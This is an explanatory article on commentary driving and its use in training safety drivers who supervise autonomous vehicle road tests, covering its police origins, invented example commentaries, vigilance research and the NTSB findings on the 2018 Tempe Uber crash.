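# Commentary driving in autonomous vehicle road tests, and how safety drivers are trained in it

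## Safety drivers and the origins of commentary driving

In commentary driving, drivers continuously say aloud what they see on the road, what may happen next and what they plan to do about it. British instructors and examiners have used it for decades with police and other advanced drivers. It has since spread to safety drivers, who are trained to supervise self-driving cars during road tests and take control when needed. In MOIA's *Change as an Opportunity*, trainers at the Volkswagen mobility company describe teaching it to the safety drivers who accompany its autonomous vehicles.

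### The job at the wheel

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions. For example, a passenger names an address, and the system pulls out from the kerb, holds its lane, stops at a red light, lets a cyclist pass and parks. The conditions, such as roads, weather and times of day, are called the system's operational design domain. A system built for motorways in dry weather leaves its domain when it reaches the end of an exit ramp or when snow begins to settle. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies a system that drives itself within such limits as Level 4.

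Level 4 cars are meant to drive without human supervision, but a prototype needs a safety driver because its developers do not yet know whether the software is good enough. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023) for automated vehicle trials, the safety driver is responsible for the safe operation of the car at all times, in both manual and automated mode. The driver must monitor the traffic and the vehicle's systems, and must be able to resume control even if the system issues no takeover demand (an alert to take over driving).

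The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of vehicle developers, divides the safety driver's work into two duties in its *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019): anticipating a failure, and controlling the vehicle if one occurs. Anticipation takes up most of a shift. Someone driving an ordinary car steers round a van blocking half the lane with little thought. A safety driver must also judge whether the car has detected the van, when the car should start slowing, and how long it is safe to wait before intervening. These judgements require knowledge of the system as well as of traffic, so the consortium wants trainees to learn how the system detects objects and plans its route around them, where its sensors are weak, and how mature the software is. It also wants people who expect the system to fail. Some of the safety drivers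 at MOIA used to drive for the company's ridepooling service in Hamburg, and Christian, one of the trainers, says that in the new role "it is no longer solely about driving".

Ordinary drivers and safety drivers both depend on hazard perception, the skill of spotting and predicting situations that may become dangerous. For example, when a ball rolls out between two parked cars, a driver with good hazard perception expects a child to follow. As Young, Crundall and Chapman note in *Commentary driver training* (2017), earlier studies linked this skill to collision risk, and video tests of it can distinguish novices from experienced drivers.

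Supervising a prototype is a different job from using driver assistance, although the two may look much alike. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts the car's speed, but the driver still steers and so has a constant reason to look at the road. A safety driver may go a long way without steering or using the pedals, and attention tends to fade in those conditions. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance excludes the assistance systems of Levels 1 and 2, as well as Level 3, at which the person in the seat must respond when the system requests help. A safety driver cannot wait for a request, because the software may fail to detect a dangerous fault.

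A takeover occurs when the safety driver resumes steering, braking or acceleration, for example by braking when the car does not slow for a van door swinging open. A disengagement is the end of automated operation, whether the driver or the system causes it. Braking for the van door causes one, and a failed sensor could cause one without any human action. California's regulators define the term by technical failures and interventions for safety, but many engineers use it for any switching-off, including one for a rest break, so the consortium avoids the word.

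Safety drivers at Argo AI, which developed self-driving software for Ford, routinely took manual control. They kept their hands hovering near the wheel, at eight and four o'clock, while a co-driver in the next seat watched the software. According to Deadline Detroit's *When Autonomous Ford Testers in Detroit Grab the Wheel Back* (2019), they had to take over in every school zone and whenever they saw an emergency vehicle with its lights flashing. Argo also trained them to step in before a doubtful situation developed. Its engineers could then use simulation to learn what the software would have done. Cautious crews produced many disengagements under this policy, so a high count does not necessarily mean the software was poor.

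Titles for the job vary more than the work itself. Argo called both crew members test specialists, while the consortium uses "in-vehicle fallback test driver". The UK government distinguishes the safety driver from the safety operator, who oversees a test but may not be in the vehicle. *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*, from the British standards body BSI, uses "safety operator" for people both inside and outside the vehicle.

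### Why people are still aboard in 2026

Waymo runs cars with nobody at the wheel in 14 American cities, so safety drivers are no longer technically necessary everywhere. But when Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, every car had a licensed driver in the front. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. Uber's service in Zagreb also uses safety drivers, as does its Tokyo pilot with Wayve and Nissan.

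In London, the immediate reason for having a safety driver is legal. The authority licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category that covers minicabs, so a driver must sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and carry legal responsibility for the whole journey, even while software does the driving. Since 15 May 2026, a permit scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has also allowed trials in Britain with or without a safety driver. No operator had completed even the scheme's first stage in London by the time of the launch, according to The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May*. The outlet warns against treating the driver's presence as evidence of how capable the software is. The law requires a driver in these cars whether the software is ready to drive without one or far from ready.

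Developers also use safety drivers to find problems in the software. The UK government expects developers to finish simulation and closed-track trials before they test on public roads, but unplanned events still happen there. Argo reported that its crews met new and unusually complex interactions between road users every day. Safety drivers at MOIA report what they see to the development teams and are often among the first to notice where a system needs work.

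A supervised service also builds up a record of disengagements, and The Next Web expects the credibility of a later permit application to depend on that record. A raw count would be weak evidence, as Argo's policy makes plain. For *A review of CAV safety benchmarking*, Reed, Balcombe and colleagues (2021) interviewed six people from the industry and related fields, who agreed that collisions, miles driven and disengagements do not give a realistic picture of how safe an automated vehicle is. The panel was small, but the objection does not depend on its size, because two crews with different habits could produce very different totals in the same car.

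The safety driver in the London car has a demanding task but little manual work. A Bloomberg reporter who rode in one described the driver's hands as still hovering over the steering wheel. Commentary driving is one method of keeping the driver mentally ready too, and it comes from conventional driving, where the driver controls the car throughout.

### From police school to test car

The Metropolitan Police set up a driving school at Hendon, in north London, to reduce accidents in its growing fleet. The official Roadcraft history dates the school to 1934, while *The Metropolitan Police Motor Driving School* (Thomas, 1959), a former inspector's account, dates it to 1935. In 1937 the police commissioner appointed Lord Cottenham, a well-known racing driver, to train the instructors. Cottenham taught them a "system of car control", a fixed order of steps for approaching each hazard in the right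 place, at the right speed and in the right gear.

Jock Taylor, a former senior instructor at Hendon, published Cottenham's notes in 1954 as *Attention All Drivers!*, a 95-page book that Motor Sport covered in its book reviews that March. The government's publishing house released an edited version for the public the following year as *Roadcraft*. The Police Foundation, the charity that has produced the handbook since 1994, also gives the dates 1937, 1954 and 1955 on its *Roadcraft* page. Later printings can be misleading about the date of first publication. The imprint of the Home Office's *Roadcraft* (1974) gives it as 1960, although the introduction mentions "former versions" of the same manual.

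The official history credits the system with cutting the force's accident rate by more than two thirds, citing a history of Metropolitan Police driver training. The Police Foundation says only that the rate fell afterwards. Neither source compares trained drivers with those who missed the training. The claim is also about the system of car control, and neither source credits Cottenham with spoken commentary.

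The 1974 manual trains drivers to think through every hazard in sequence, which gives them the material for a commentary, though its table of contents lists no chapter on speaking it aloud. It defines a hazard as anything that makes the driver change course or speed, and sorts hazards into three types: physical features such as bends and crossroads, the movements of other road users, and changes in surface or weather. At each hazard the driver considers six steps in order, from choosing a course, through mirrors, signals, brakes and gear, to accelerating away. The Home Office calls concentration the keystone of good driving, because the smallest detail often gives the clue to what will happen next. It also rejects the idea that good drivers drive automatically.

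Spoken commentary was part of advanced civilian driving tests in Britain by July 1966. The Institute of Advanced Motorists, a non-profit body formed in March 1956, offered a two-hour test well above the standard of the ordinary licence, and candidates failed nearly half of the more than 110,000 attempts in its first ten years. *Advanced Driving Tests In U.K*, a July 1966 article by the London correspondent of the New Zealand newspaper The Press, describes what the examiners wanted. Candidates should observe closely enough to take guidance from reflections in shop windows, or from a bus conductor's hand rising to ring the bell. They should also give "a simple running commentary" on their observations and intentions. Every examiner held a class one police driving certificate, so the practice may have come from the police and may be much older than 1966, but the article does not trace its origin.

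Later accounts make the link with police work explicit. Young and colleagues describe commentary as a way to train advanced drivers and the emergency services' rapid-response drivers. They add that New Zealand had made it part of the test for a full licence, which gave novices a reason to practise it. Smart Driving, a British course for would-be driving instructors, sets its students four commentary projects, on the grounds that an instructor must be able to describe what is happening ahead.

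Examiners also value commentary because it lets them hear what a driver has noticed. A candidate who misses a side road may drive past it in the same way as one who sees it and judges it harmless. Reed and colleagues built on this use in a proposal for the British standards body. Their "digital commentary driving" would continuously collect data on what an automated vehicle perceives, decides and does, with no speech or safety driver involved. Assessors could then use the data to judge the vehicle somewhat as an examiner judges a candidate.

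Commentary driving reached automated vehicle testing through the training of safety drivers. MOIA calls it central to the theory stage of its course, in which participants continuously describe what is happening around them. Saskia, one of the trainers, says it feels unusual at first but teaches people to perceive consciously what they would otherwise react to by intuition. The old police manual made a similar argument against driving automatically. MOIA does not say where its trainers found the method, so the conclusion that it came from Hendon is an inference from this similarity.

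### Training commentary and live commentary

A safety driver might speak a commentary in two situations. Trainees use training commentary during a course to build habits of observation, which should remain when they stop speaking aloud. A safety driver would give live commentary while supervising an automated vehicle in a road test, in real traffic, where they might have to take over at any moment.

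Evidence that commentary helps learners does not show that live commentary helps safety drivers in test cars. Speaking takes effort, and it could interfere when a driver has to react within a second or two. Young and colleagues found that people who gave a commentary during a video test of hazard perception did worse on the test, even after practice. They use "live" for any commentary spoken during the test, but their participants watched filmed traffic and did not supervise a vehicle. The result is a reason for caution about live commentary in test cars, though it does not show how large the effect would be there.

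MOIA's published description describes commentary only as a training exercise. The exercise is part of the theory stage, which comes before a test track in Munich and then real traffic in Hamburg, where trainees apply what they have learned. The company does not specify whether trainees continue the commentary in Hamburg or stop speaking but keep the habit of looking. The Next Web's two reports on the London service do not mention commentary.

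Test crews talk on the road when there is something to report, and the speaker is often someone other than the person at the wheel. A live commentary would instead come continuously from the safety driver. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends having at least two people aboard in early testing, and says they should tell each other about important objects, surroundings and system states clearly and without hesitation. At Argo, the co-driver warned the person at the wheel of situations that might require a takeover.

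## What a driver says in a running commentary

A driver giving a running commentary might say, "Parked van on the left. The cyclist will have to move out round it, so I'm holding back." The first part is an observation, and the second adds a prediction and a plan. NZTA's *Dealing with hazards*, official advice for drivers in New Zealand, sets out a matching routine: watch, predict, decide, act.

### Observation, prediction and plan

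Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, recorded an advanced driving instructor giving a commentary as he drove through London. They analysed three hour-long videos containing 87 stops and 60 lane changes. The instructor usually announced an observation and then his plan, sometimes with the road rule behind it. General remarks about buildings or people on the pavement came last, once the car was moving steadily.

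In each observation, the driver named a type of road user, what it was doing and where it was. When a vehicle on the left had its indicator on, for example, he called it "live" and said he would leave space in case it moved out. He also talked about options he had rejected, saying that if he had tried to go round a bus, he would have ended up behind a vehicle that was already there. A listener can learn from such remarks why the driver is waiting, which is hard to judge from the waiting alone. The order of his commentary was his own habit, though, and he sometimes stated a plan only while carrying it out or afterwards.

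A driver's observation starts far ahead, but it also has to cover the sides and rear. The instructor looked as far as his limit point, the farthest point to which a driver has a clear, uninterrupted view of the road surface. In *Think Aloud Protocol Applied in Naturalistic Driving for Driving Rules Generation* (Monsalve, Aliane and colleagues, 2020), one experienced driver spoke his thoughts while taking five roundabouts ten times each, and the researchers needed eight viewing directions to classify where he was looking. Trainers at MOIA want safety drivers to observe just as broadly, and call this a 360-degree view.

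The prediction takes more skill because much of what matters is out of sight. In its 1974 manual, the Home Office tells police drivers to base their plans on what they can see, what they cannot see, and what they may reasonably expect to develop. It argues that bends, buildings and other traffic hide so much of a British road that drivers can rarely rely on sight alone. Later editions of the manual use the term "observation link" for the step from a visible clue to a likely event. TRL's *Can I see you?* quotes the example that if traffic is turning ahead, other vehicles may emerge.

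For town driving, the Home Office lists exhaust smoke or a turning front wheel as clues that a parked car may be about to move off. It also notes that a cyclist often glances over the right shoulder before swerving right, and may give no arm signal. Safe Driving for Life's *How to read the road for hidden dangers* adds that when a car has just pulled in, the driver's door may open. If a pedestrian closes the passenger door of a parked car, the car will often pull out straight afterwards.

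Drivers on a quiet road can talk about dangers they have not yet seen. SmartDriving's *Commentary driving*, part of the British instructors' course, suggests that dustbins on the pavement may mean there is a lorry round the corner. A cattle warning sign is a reason to watch for mud, farm vehicles and loose animals.

### Ranking, brevity and timing

Drivers can't describe everything relevant in complex traffic, because speech carries too little information. Reed and colleagues cite an estimate of about 39 bits per second. Drivers therefore have to choose what to mention, and an examiner can tell from their choices what they consider dangerous. An omission is harder to interpret, because the driver may have noticed something but thought it less important than what they mentioned.

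Instructors' main rule is to mention first whatever might change the car's speed or position. SmartDriving calls these the "must mention items". A child about to run into the road comes before the damp surface, even though the damp will affect braking. If something more urgent appears, the driver should stop mid-sentence and describe that instead. SmartDriving's *Keeping your commentary simple* lists many things a good commentary includes, such as the weather, the location, the road surface, traffic signs and the actions of other road users. No driver could mention them all at every junction, so the list is more useful as a reminder of where to look than as a script.

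Short phrases give a driver time to comment on more of what is happening. Mock Theory Test's *What is a commentary drive and how can it improve your driving* recommends saying "mirror" in town instead of "checking my mirrors now". It also warns against general statements, because they do not describe what is happening. 911 Driving School's *The Importance of Commentary Driving* also accepts phrases instead of full sentences, if they are specific. "Lights green, may change" tells the listener what the driver is preparing for, whereas "busy junction" gives little information.

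SmartDriving advises drivers to comment on each hazard before the car reaches it, and to be talking about the next one by the time the car arrives. A driver may look at a hazard once or twice before it is time to mention it. This means speech lags behind observation even in a good commentary, so the moment a driver says "cyclist" is a poor measure of when the driver noticed one.

Too much detail is one sign of a poor commentary. SmartDriving gives the example of a driver who slows for a "little old lady" and goes on to describe her long green coat and slightly overweight terrier. The driver doesn't say what else is around or what makes slowing down safe. A bare list such as "van, cyclist, bus, crossing" covers more of the street but leaves out what the driver expects to happen and plans to do.

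The driving may also suffer. According to SmartDriving's *What is a commentary drive?*, some beginners slow down while they search for words, and others dwell too long on one part of the scene. The course's remedy is a brisk drive early on a Sunday morning, using short statements that fit the pace of the car. Instructors base these rules on teaching practice, which is separate from the experimental evidence on how speaking affects driving.

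### Thirty seconds on an urban street

The table below gives two invented commentaries on the same scene. The car is travelling at 20 mph along a two-way British street. A van is parked on the left, a cyclist is riding between the car and the van, and a bus is waiting at a stop farther on. A person drives the car in the first version, and an automated driving system drives it in the second while a safety driver supervises.

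| Seconds | On the street | Manual driver | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The cyclist approaches the parked van. | "Parked van left, cyclist before it. Cyclist will have to move out." | "Parked van left, cyclist before it, will move out. Car should slow." |
| 5–10 | The gap between cyclist and van shrinks. | "Mirror, clear behind. Easing off, staying behind the cyclist." | "If it isn't slowing by the lamp post, I brake." |
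| 10–15 | The cyclist looks over her right shoulder and moves out. | "Shoulder check, she's coming out. Holding back. Driver in the van, door may open." | "It's slowing. Cyclist coming out. Car should hold back. If it starts to pass, I brake." |
| 15–20 | The cyclist passes the van and the car follows. The bus closes its doors. | "Passing the van, wide. Bus at the stop, doors closing, it may go." | "Van door may open. Car should pass wide. If it doesn't, I brake." |
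| 20–25 | The cyclist moves back to the left. Beyond her, the bus indicates right. | "Bus indicating, cyclist may go round it. Mirror, braking, leaving room for both." | "Bus indicating, cyclist may go round it. Car should brake by the shelter, or I do." |
| 25–30 | The bus pulls out and the cyclist slows behind it. | "Bus moving, cyclist waiting. Staying back, watching for people crossing." | "It's braking. Bus moving, cyclist waiting. Watching for people crossing." |

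The manual driver's plans cover only the driver's own actions, such as easing off, holding back and braking. The safety driver replaces most of these with statements of what the car should do and what would prompt a takeover. Where possible, the trigger is something visible, such as the lamp post or the bus shelter, because "I'll brake if it looks wrong" would leave the decision until the car was already close to the cyclist. The safety driver also checks the car's response aloud, with "it's slowing" and "it's braking", because the software may not have predicted the cyclist's movements correctly even if the driver has.

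These additions take time. The manual driver speaks 71 words in the 30 seconds and the safety driver 77, which leaves little room for more. To fit in the expectations and triggers, the safety driver drops both spoken mirror checks and mentions the bus about five seconds later than the manual driver does. The safety driver must still check the mirrors, because a driver who is about to brake hard needs to know what is behind. In the roundabout recordings, the driver also often left obvious actions unspoken when there was too much going on, and Monsalve and colleagues had to add them from the video.

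Published sources support only part of the safety driver's version, namely the attention to the car's next move and the readiness to brake. The trainers at MOIA say that safety drivers must always be prepared, and that training helps them better understand how the vehicle perceives and responds to its surroundings. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium also emphasizes anticipating failures.

Saying the expected action and the trigger aloud has no such support. MOIA reports that trainees describe what is happening around them, but that would fit the manual driver's words equally well. The wording, landmarks and braking points in the table are invented. A developer with a cautious policy, such as Argo AI's, would probably set the triggers earlier.

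### Other speech in the test car

A safety driver's commentary reports what the driver has already noticed, while a co-driver, who watches the software, can often warn the driver of something the driver doesn't know. In the street example, the co-driver might say "it hasn't picked up the cyclist" several seconds before the driver could tell from the car's failure to slow.

Such a warning is useful only if the safety driver hears it in time. A continuous commentary could make it harder to hear, because two people would be talking at once. A crew that combined live commentary with co-driver warnings would need a rule for who stops talking. SmartDriving's advice to break off for anything more urgent would be a sensible start. However, it applies to drivers interrupting their own speech, which is easier than noticing that someone else is speaking.

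Voice notes are meant for engineers rather than for the driver. MOIA says on its help page for passengers that its safety drivers document their observations this way to help train and improve the system. Passengers may hear an alert tone while a driver is logging feedback. A note that the car braked late for a bus, for example, would be useful to an engineer afterwards but would come too late to help the driver prepare for that bus. Commentary has to come before the event to help the driver, and nobody needs to record it.

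MOIA's test vehicles carry one or two safety drivers. A driver working alone has to both supervise the vehicle and record the notes. The help page does not describe a running commentary, and the notes are not evidence that drivers give one.

The company also asks passengers to talk to the safety drivers as little as possible and to avoid loud conversations and unnecessary noise, so that the drivers can stay fully focused on their task. A passenger with an urgent question can press a support button that connects to the fleet control centre, whose staff speak through the vehicle's loudspeakers. In an emergency, an SOS/Stop button opens an audio and video link to the centre, and the safety driver also helps.

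A company that teaches its drivers to talk continuously can still have reason to ask passengers not to talk to them, because conversation makes different demands from commentary. Drivers giving a commentary choose what to say about the road and can stop whenever the traffic requires it. A passenger may ask about the fare just as a cyclist moves out, and the driver may feel obliged to answer. Loud conversation could also drown out a warning from a second safety driver, although MOIA does not mention this.

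### Reports from the vehicle itself

Reed and colleagues proposed digital commentary driving, in which the vehicle would record a standard set of data under the headings perception, decision, reaction and feedback.

When the bus in the street example began to move, the perception data would show when the system detected it, along with estimates of its type, distance and future path, each with a confidence level. The decision data would show how the system ranked the bus and the cyclist as hazards to avoid. The reaction data would show the system's planned path and target speed, and the feedback data would show how closely the vehicle passed the bus and the cyclist.

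The vehicle can report far more than a person can because it doesn't have to speak. Even so, Reed and colleagues expect the record to need only about a megabyte per hour of driving, a tiny fraction of the data the system processes. Developers would not have to reveal how they arrived at any of the values, so their commercial secrets would be protected. After a collision or near miss, investigators could use the record to find out whether the system had failed to detect the bus or had detected it but ranked it too low.

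The proposal assumes that an automated vehicle must work out these quantities to drive. That is plausible for software that detects objects, predicts their movements and plans a route in separate stages. It is less certain for end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns camera images into driving commands and need not contain a ranked list of hazards. Reed and colleagues accept that machine learning may make some of the processing inaccessible, but argue that such vehicles still need to be transparent. They recommend further work with developers to find out how much of the data can be collected. In BSI's *Digital Commentary Driving* (2021), Nick Fleming, the body's head of transport standards, said only that the technique "could" provide assurance.

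### Recorded commentary as training data

Wayve, which makes this kind of end-to-end software, has used drivers' commentary to address the same problem. When it announced LINGO-1 in 2023, Wayve said it had trained the model on data from expert drivers who commentated as they drove. The model could comment on a driving scene, explain the reasons for an action and answer questions. The Decoder's *Knight Rider lite* reports that the data combined images, speech and driving actions collected in London, and that Wayve put the model's accuracy at 60% of a human driver's. Both accounts refer to people driving, and neither mentions commentary by safety drivers supervising an automated car.

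Unlike LINGO-1, which only explained driving, LINGO-2 also controls the vehicle, and it explains its decisions in real time, according to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*. Wood (2024), in *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2*, describes it as the first model combining vision, language and action to be tested on public roads. A fluent explanation is still weaker evidence than the record Reed and colleagues proposed, because it could give a cyclist as the reason for slowing when something else in the image had caused the model to brake.

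Some of the language data came from short labels that Wayve's driving operators wrote for recorded events in which the car's behaviour changed (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *LingoQA*). One label, "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop", has much the same form as a good spoken comment. The researchers used a language model to turn these labels into questions and answers. Together with denser annotations of three half-hour drives, the labels yielded about 420,000 question-and-answer pairs on 28,000 short video clips.

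Human commentary makes awkward training data because drivers leave things out. Monsalve and colleagues, who wanted to derive driving rules from their recordings, sometimes had to guess what the driver had intended. *SimLingo* (2025) avoids these gaps by using a program to build its "commentary" from templates and the saved state of a driving simulator. The first sentence states what the car is doing on its route and why, for example changing lane to get round an obstacle. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same kind of labels. These labels are consistent and easy to produce in bulk, but the reasons in them come from the algorithm that drove the simulated car, so a model trained on them doesn't learn what an experienced driver would have noticed.

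## Why attention lapses when the car drives itself

Safety drivers may fail to take over in time because they have become worse at noticing rare events (the vigilance decrement), trust the car too much (overtrust), or have lost track of the traffic around it (loss of situation awareness). These problems often occur together, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

### Vigilance, trust and awareness

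The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. If the automated driving system has not detected a cyclist who is about to move out around a parked van, a driver with a vigilance decrement can be looking at the road and still notice her late, or not at all. Psychologists have also found the decrement in people who monitor computer networks for intrusions, operate semi-automated trains or oversee industrial processes.

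Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance justifies. An overtrusting driver sees a cyclist in good time but assumes the car has detected her too, and waits for it to slow. Overtrust also makes looking away seem harmless. It comes from experience of the system rather than from time at the wheel that shift, so it can affect a driver in the first minute.

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of situation awareness as perception, comprehension and projection. A driver has to notice what is there, understand what it means and judge what will happen next. Someone who has just looked up from a screen may see a cyclist at once and brake hard without knowing that a lorry is close behind.

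Overtrust may make drivers less vigilant, and less vigilant drivers are less aware of their surroundings, according to Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021) in *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A rest may restore a tired driver's attention, but it won't correct a belief that the car never misses cyclists. Lessons on the sensors' weaknesses may correct that belief without making the driver aware of what is behind the car at a given moment.

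### Why better software is harder to supervise

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium warns that as the technology improves and failures become rarer, test drivers have to stay vigilant for longer. For example, if a hypothetical car averages 20 mph and fails dangerously once every 100 miles, its driver has to step in about once every five hours. If the software improves so that the car fails a tenth as often, the average time between interventions rises to 50 hours. At four hours of supervision a day, the driver would go about two and a half working weeks without needing to step in.

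In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal Uber test crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board says, citing earlier research, that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. A good record therefore weakens supervision, because the driver waits longer between failures and has reason to believe that nothing will go wrong.

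Better software can still make a test safer overall. The danger depends on the number of failures multiplied by the share the driver misses. Over 10,000 miles, the first car in the example fails 100 times, and a driver who misses 2% leaves two failures uncaught. The improved car fails ten times. If the driver now misses 10%, one failure goes uncaught, so a tenfold drop in failures has only halved the danger. If the driver missed more than 20%, the improved car would be more dangerous than the first.

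A count of disengagements doesn't show how many failures occurred, because the share that drivers missed is unknown until one causes a collision or a near miss. The consortium advises against watching less closely after a run of successful tests.

### Experiments on watching an automated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the vigilance decrement occurs in cars. Participants sat in a simulator for 40 minutes while the car drove itself, and watched for hazards that its automation could not detect. The hazards were cars stopped at junctions with their front ends jutting into the participant's lane. Most stopped cars were safely out of the way, so participants had to examine each one.

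Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, and their reactions slowed, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, which does not fit the common view that supervisors have too little to do.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the decline. The underload view is that monotony bores people until their attention drifts, so an extra task, such as giving a commentary, might help. The overload view is that continuous watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them, so an extra task would make matters worse.

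Sixty drivers, most of them young, later did a version of the same drive that could separate the two explanations. Depending on the driver, a stopped car appeared every two or four seconds, and the cars either alternated between left and right or appeared on a random side. Drivers detected a smaller share of the hazards when cars came more often or on a random side, which is consistent with the overload view. Most of the decline over time came between the first ten minutes and the second.

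These drives differed from road testing in ways that could affect how much attention declined. In the second version, fog hid each stopped car until it was close, and the car was then visible for only about a third of a second. A safety driver can often watch a hazard develop for several seconds and look again. A dangerous car also appeared every 38 to 75 seconds on average, whereas a safety driver may wait days for a hazard. The experiments show that attention can fade within half an hour, but we can't use them to predict what share of failures a safety driver would miss.

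Some evidence comes from a test on real roads, described in the review *Underload on the Road*, in which motorway drivers pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly when the car was partially automated than when they drove it themselves, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated session. The vibration had nothing to do with traffic, so the test measured general alertness rather than skill at finding hazards.

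Another simulator experiment, *Mind the road*, found a weaker effect than Greenlee's work, but in the same direction. The researchers recorded brain activity and timed responses to hazards while people drove manually or supervised partial automation. Neither the time spent driving nor the type of driving had an overall effect on response times, but responses slowed slightly over time under automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving.

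Greenlee draws a stronger conclusion in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). He says that drivers of automated cars must stay alert and ready to take over, and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening". This claim is too broad for the evidence as a whole, because the decline was small in one experiment and the participants in his own experiment had no training as safety drivers.

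Looking away from the road does not always slow hazard detection. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (2016), Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues gave people visual tasks of different lengths and then showed them a road scene. The length of the task did not affect how often or how quickly people detected an imminent hazard. The researchers concluded that a danger straight ahead captures attention automatically.

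This is reassuring only if the driver looks up in time. The parked van and the cyclist become an imminent hazard only when the cyclist moves out, and a driver who relies on danger to attract their attention will miss the seconds in which gentle braking would have been enough.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car was a safety driver, whom Uber called a vehicle operator. She had been on public roads for 39 minutes and was on her second loop of a test route. The automated system had been in control for the last 19 minutes. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

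| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph. | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead. The system classifies her as a vehicle. | Still looking down. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other". Predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane. | Still looking down. |
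| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path. | Still looking down. |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it. | Still looking down. |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses hard braking for one second, without an alert. | Looks up about one second before impact. |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. | Looking at the road. |
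| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes the wheel. | Steers left. |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph. | Brakes 0.7 seconds later. |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a marked crossing. They had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, and they relied on the safety driver to handle a real emergency.

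Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its braking avoided the collision in 17.

The safety driver had a clear view of the pedestrian from the moment the system first detected her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash. But the driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down toward where she had put it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the first loop, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

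The crash is a poor example of the vigilance decrement, although people often discuss the two together. The driver put the phone in the console before she set off, so her attention did not simply fade during the trip. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, its term for inadequate monitoring of an automated system. Overtrust is a plausible reason for it, because she had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, but nobody had measured how much she trusted the car. When she looked up, she had about a second to work out what was in front of her.

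Lack of training does not explain the crash. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and used motorised dummies as pedestrians, some of them crossing where they should not. The company told its drivers to hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, partly to keep them vigilant. Investigators ruled out both fatigue and ignorance of the system as causes. The crash suggests that drivers may learn any technique on a course, including commentary, and still not use it months later, when they are alone in the car at night.

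Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried a second crew member, who sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified note-taking, and it gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver in the Tempe crash had started her training as a note-taker and switched to working alone that October. In the NTSB's view, the change removed someone who might have spotted the pedestrian and whose presence reminded the driver of her duties. It also gave the remaining driver an occasional reason to look away from the road.

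Uber could have discovered the phone use because the driver-facing camera recorded every trip, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used these checks to catch 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe driver's recordings, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

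The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing that December, it again put two people in each car and added a camera system to monitor the driver's attention.

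### How speaking is supposed to help

A safety driver who is only waiting for the software to go wrong may have nothing to do for 50 hours. Commentary has the driver find and name the next parked van, side road or cyclist every few seconds. To say "parked van left", the driver must have looked far enough ahead to see it. If watching is so hard because failures are rare, commentary should reduce the vigilance decrement.

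Saying "cyclist will move out" next requires the driver to connect the van with the cyclist and predict what the cyclist will do, which are the second and third parts of situation awareness. A driver who has lost track of the scene can still name objects but will struggle to add the prediction.

A spoken plan could work against overtrust. If the driver says that the car should slow before the lamp post and that they will brake if it doesn't, they have decided in advance when to intervene. Without that decision, it is easy to keep waiting for the software to respond.

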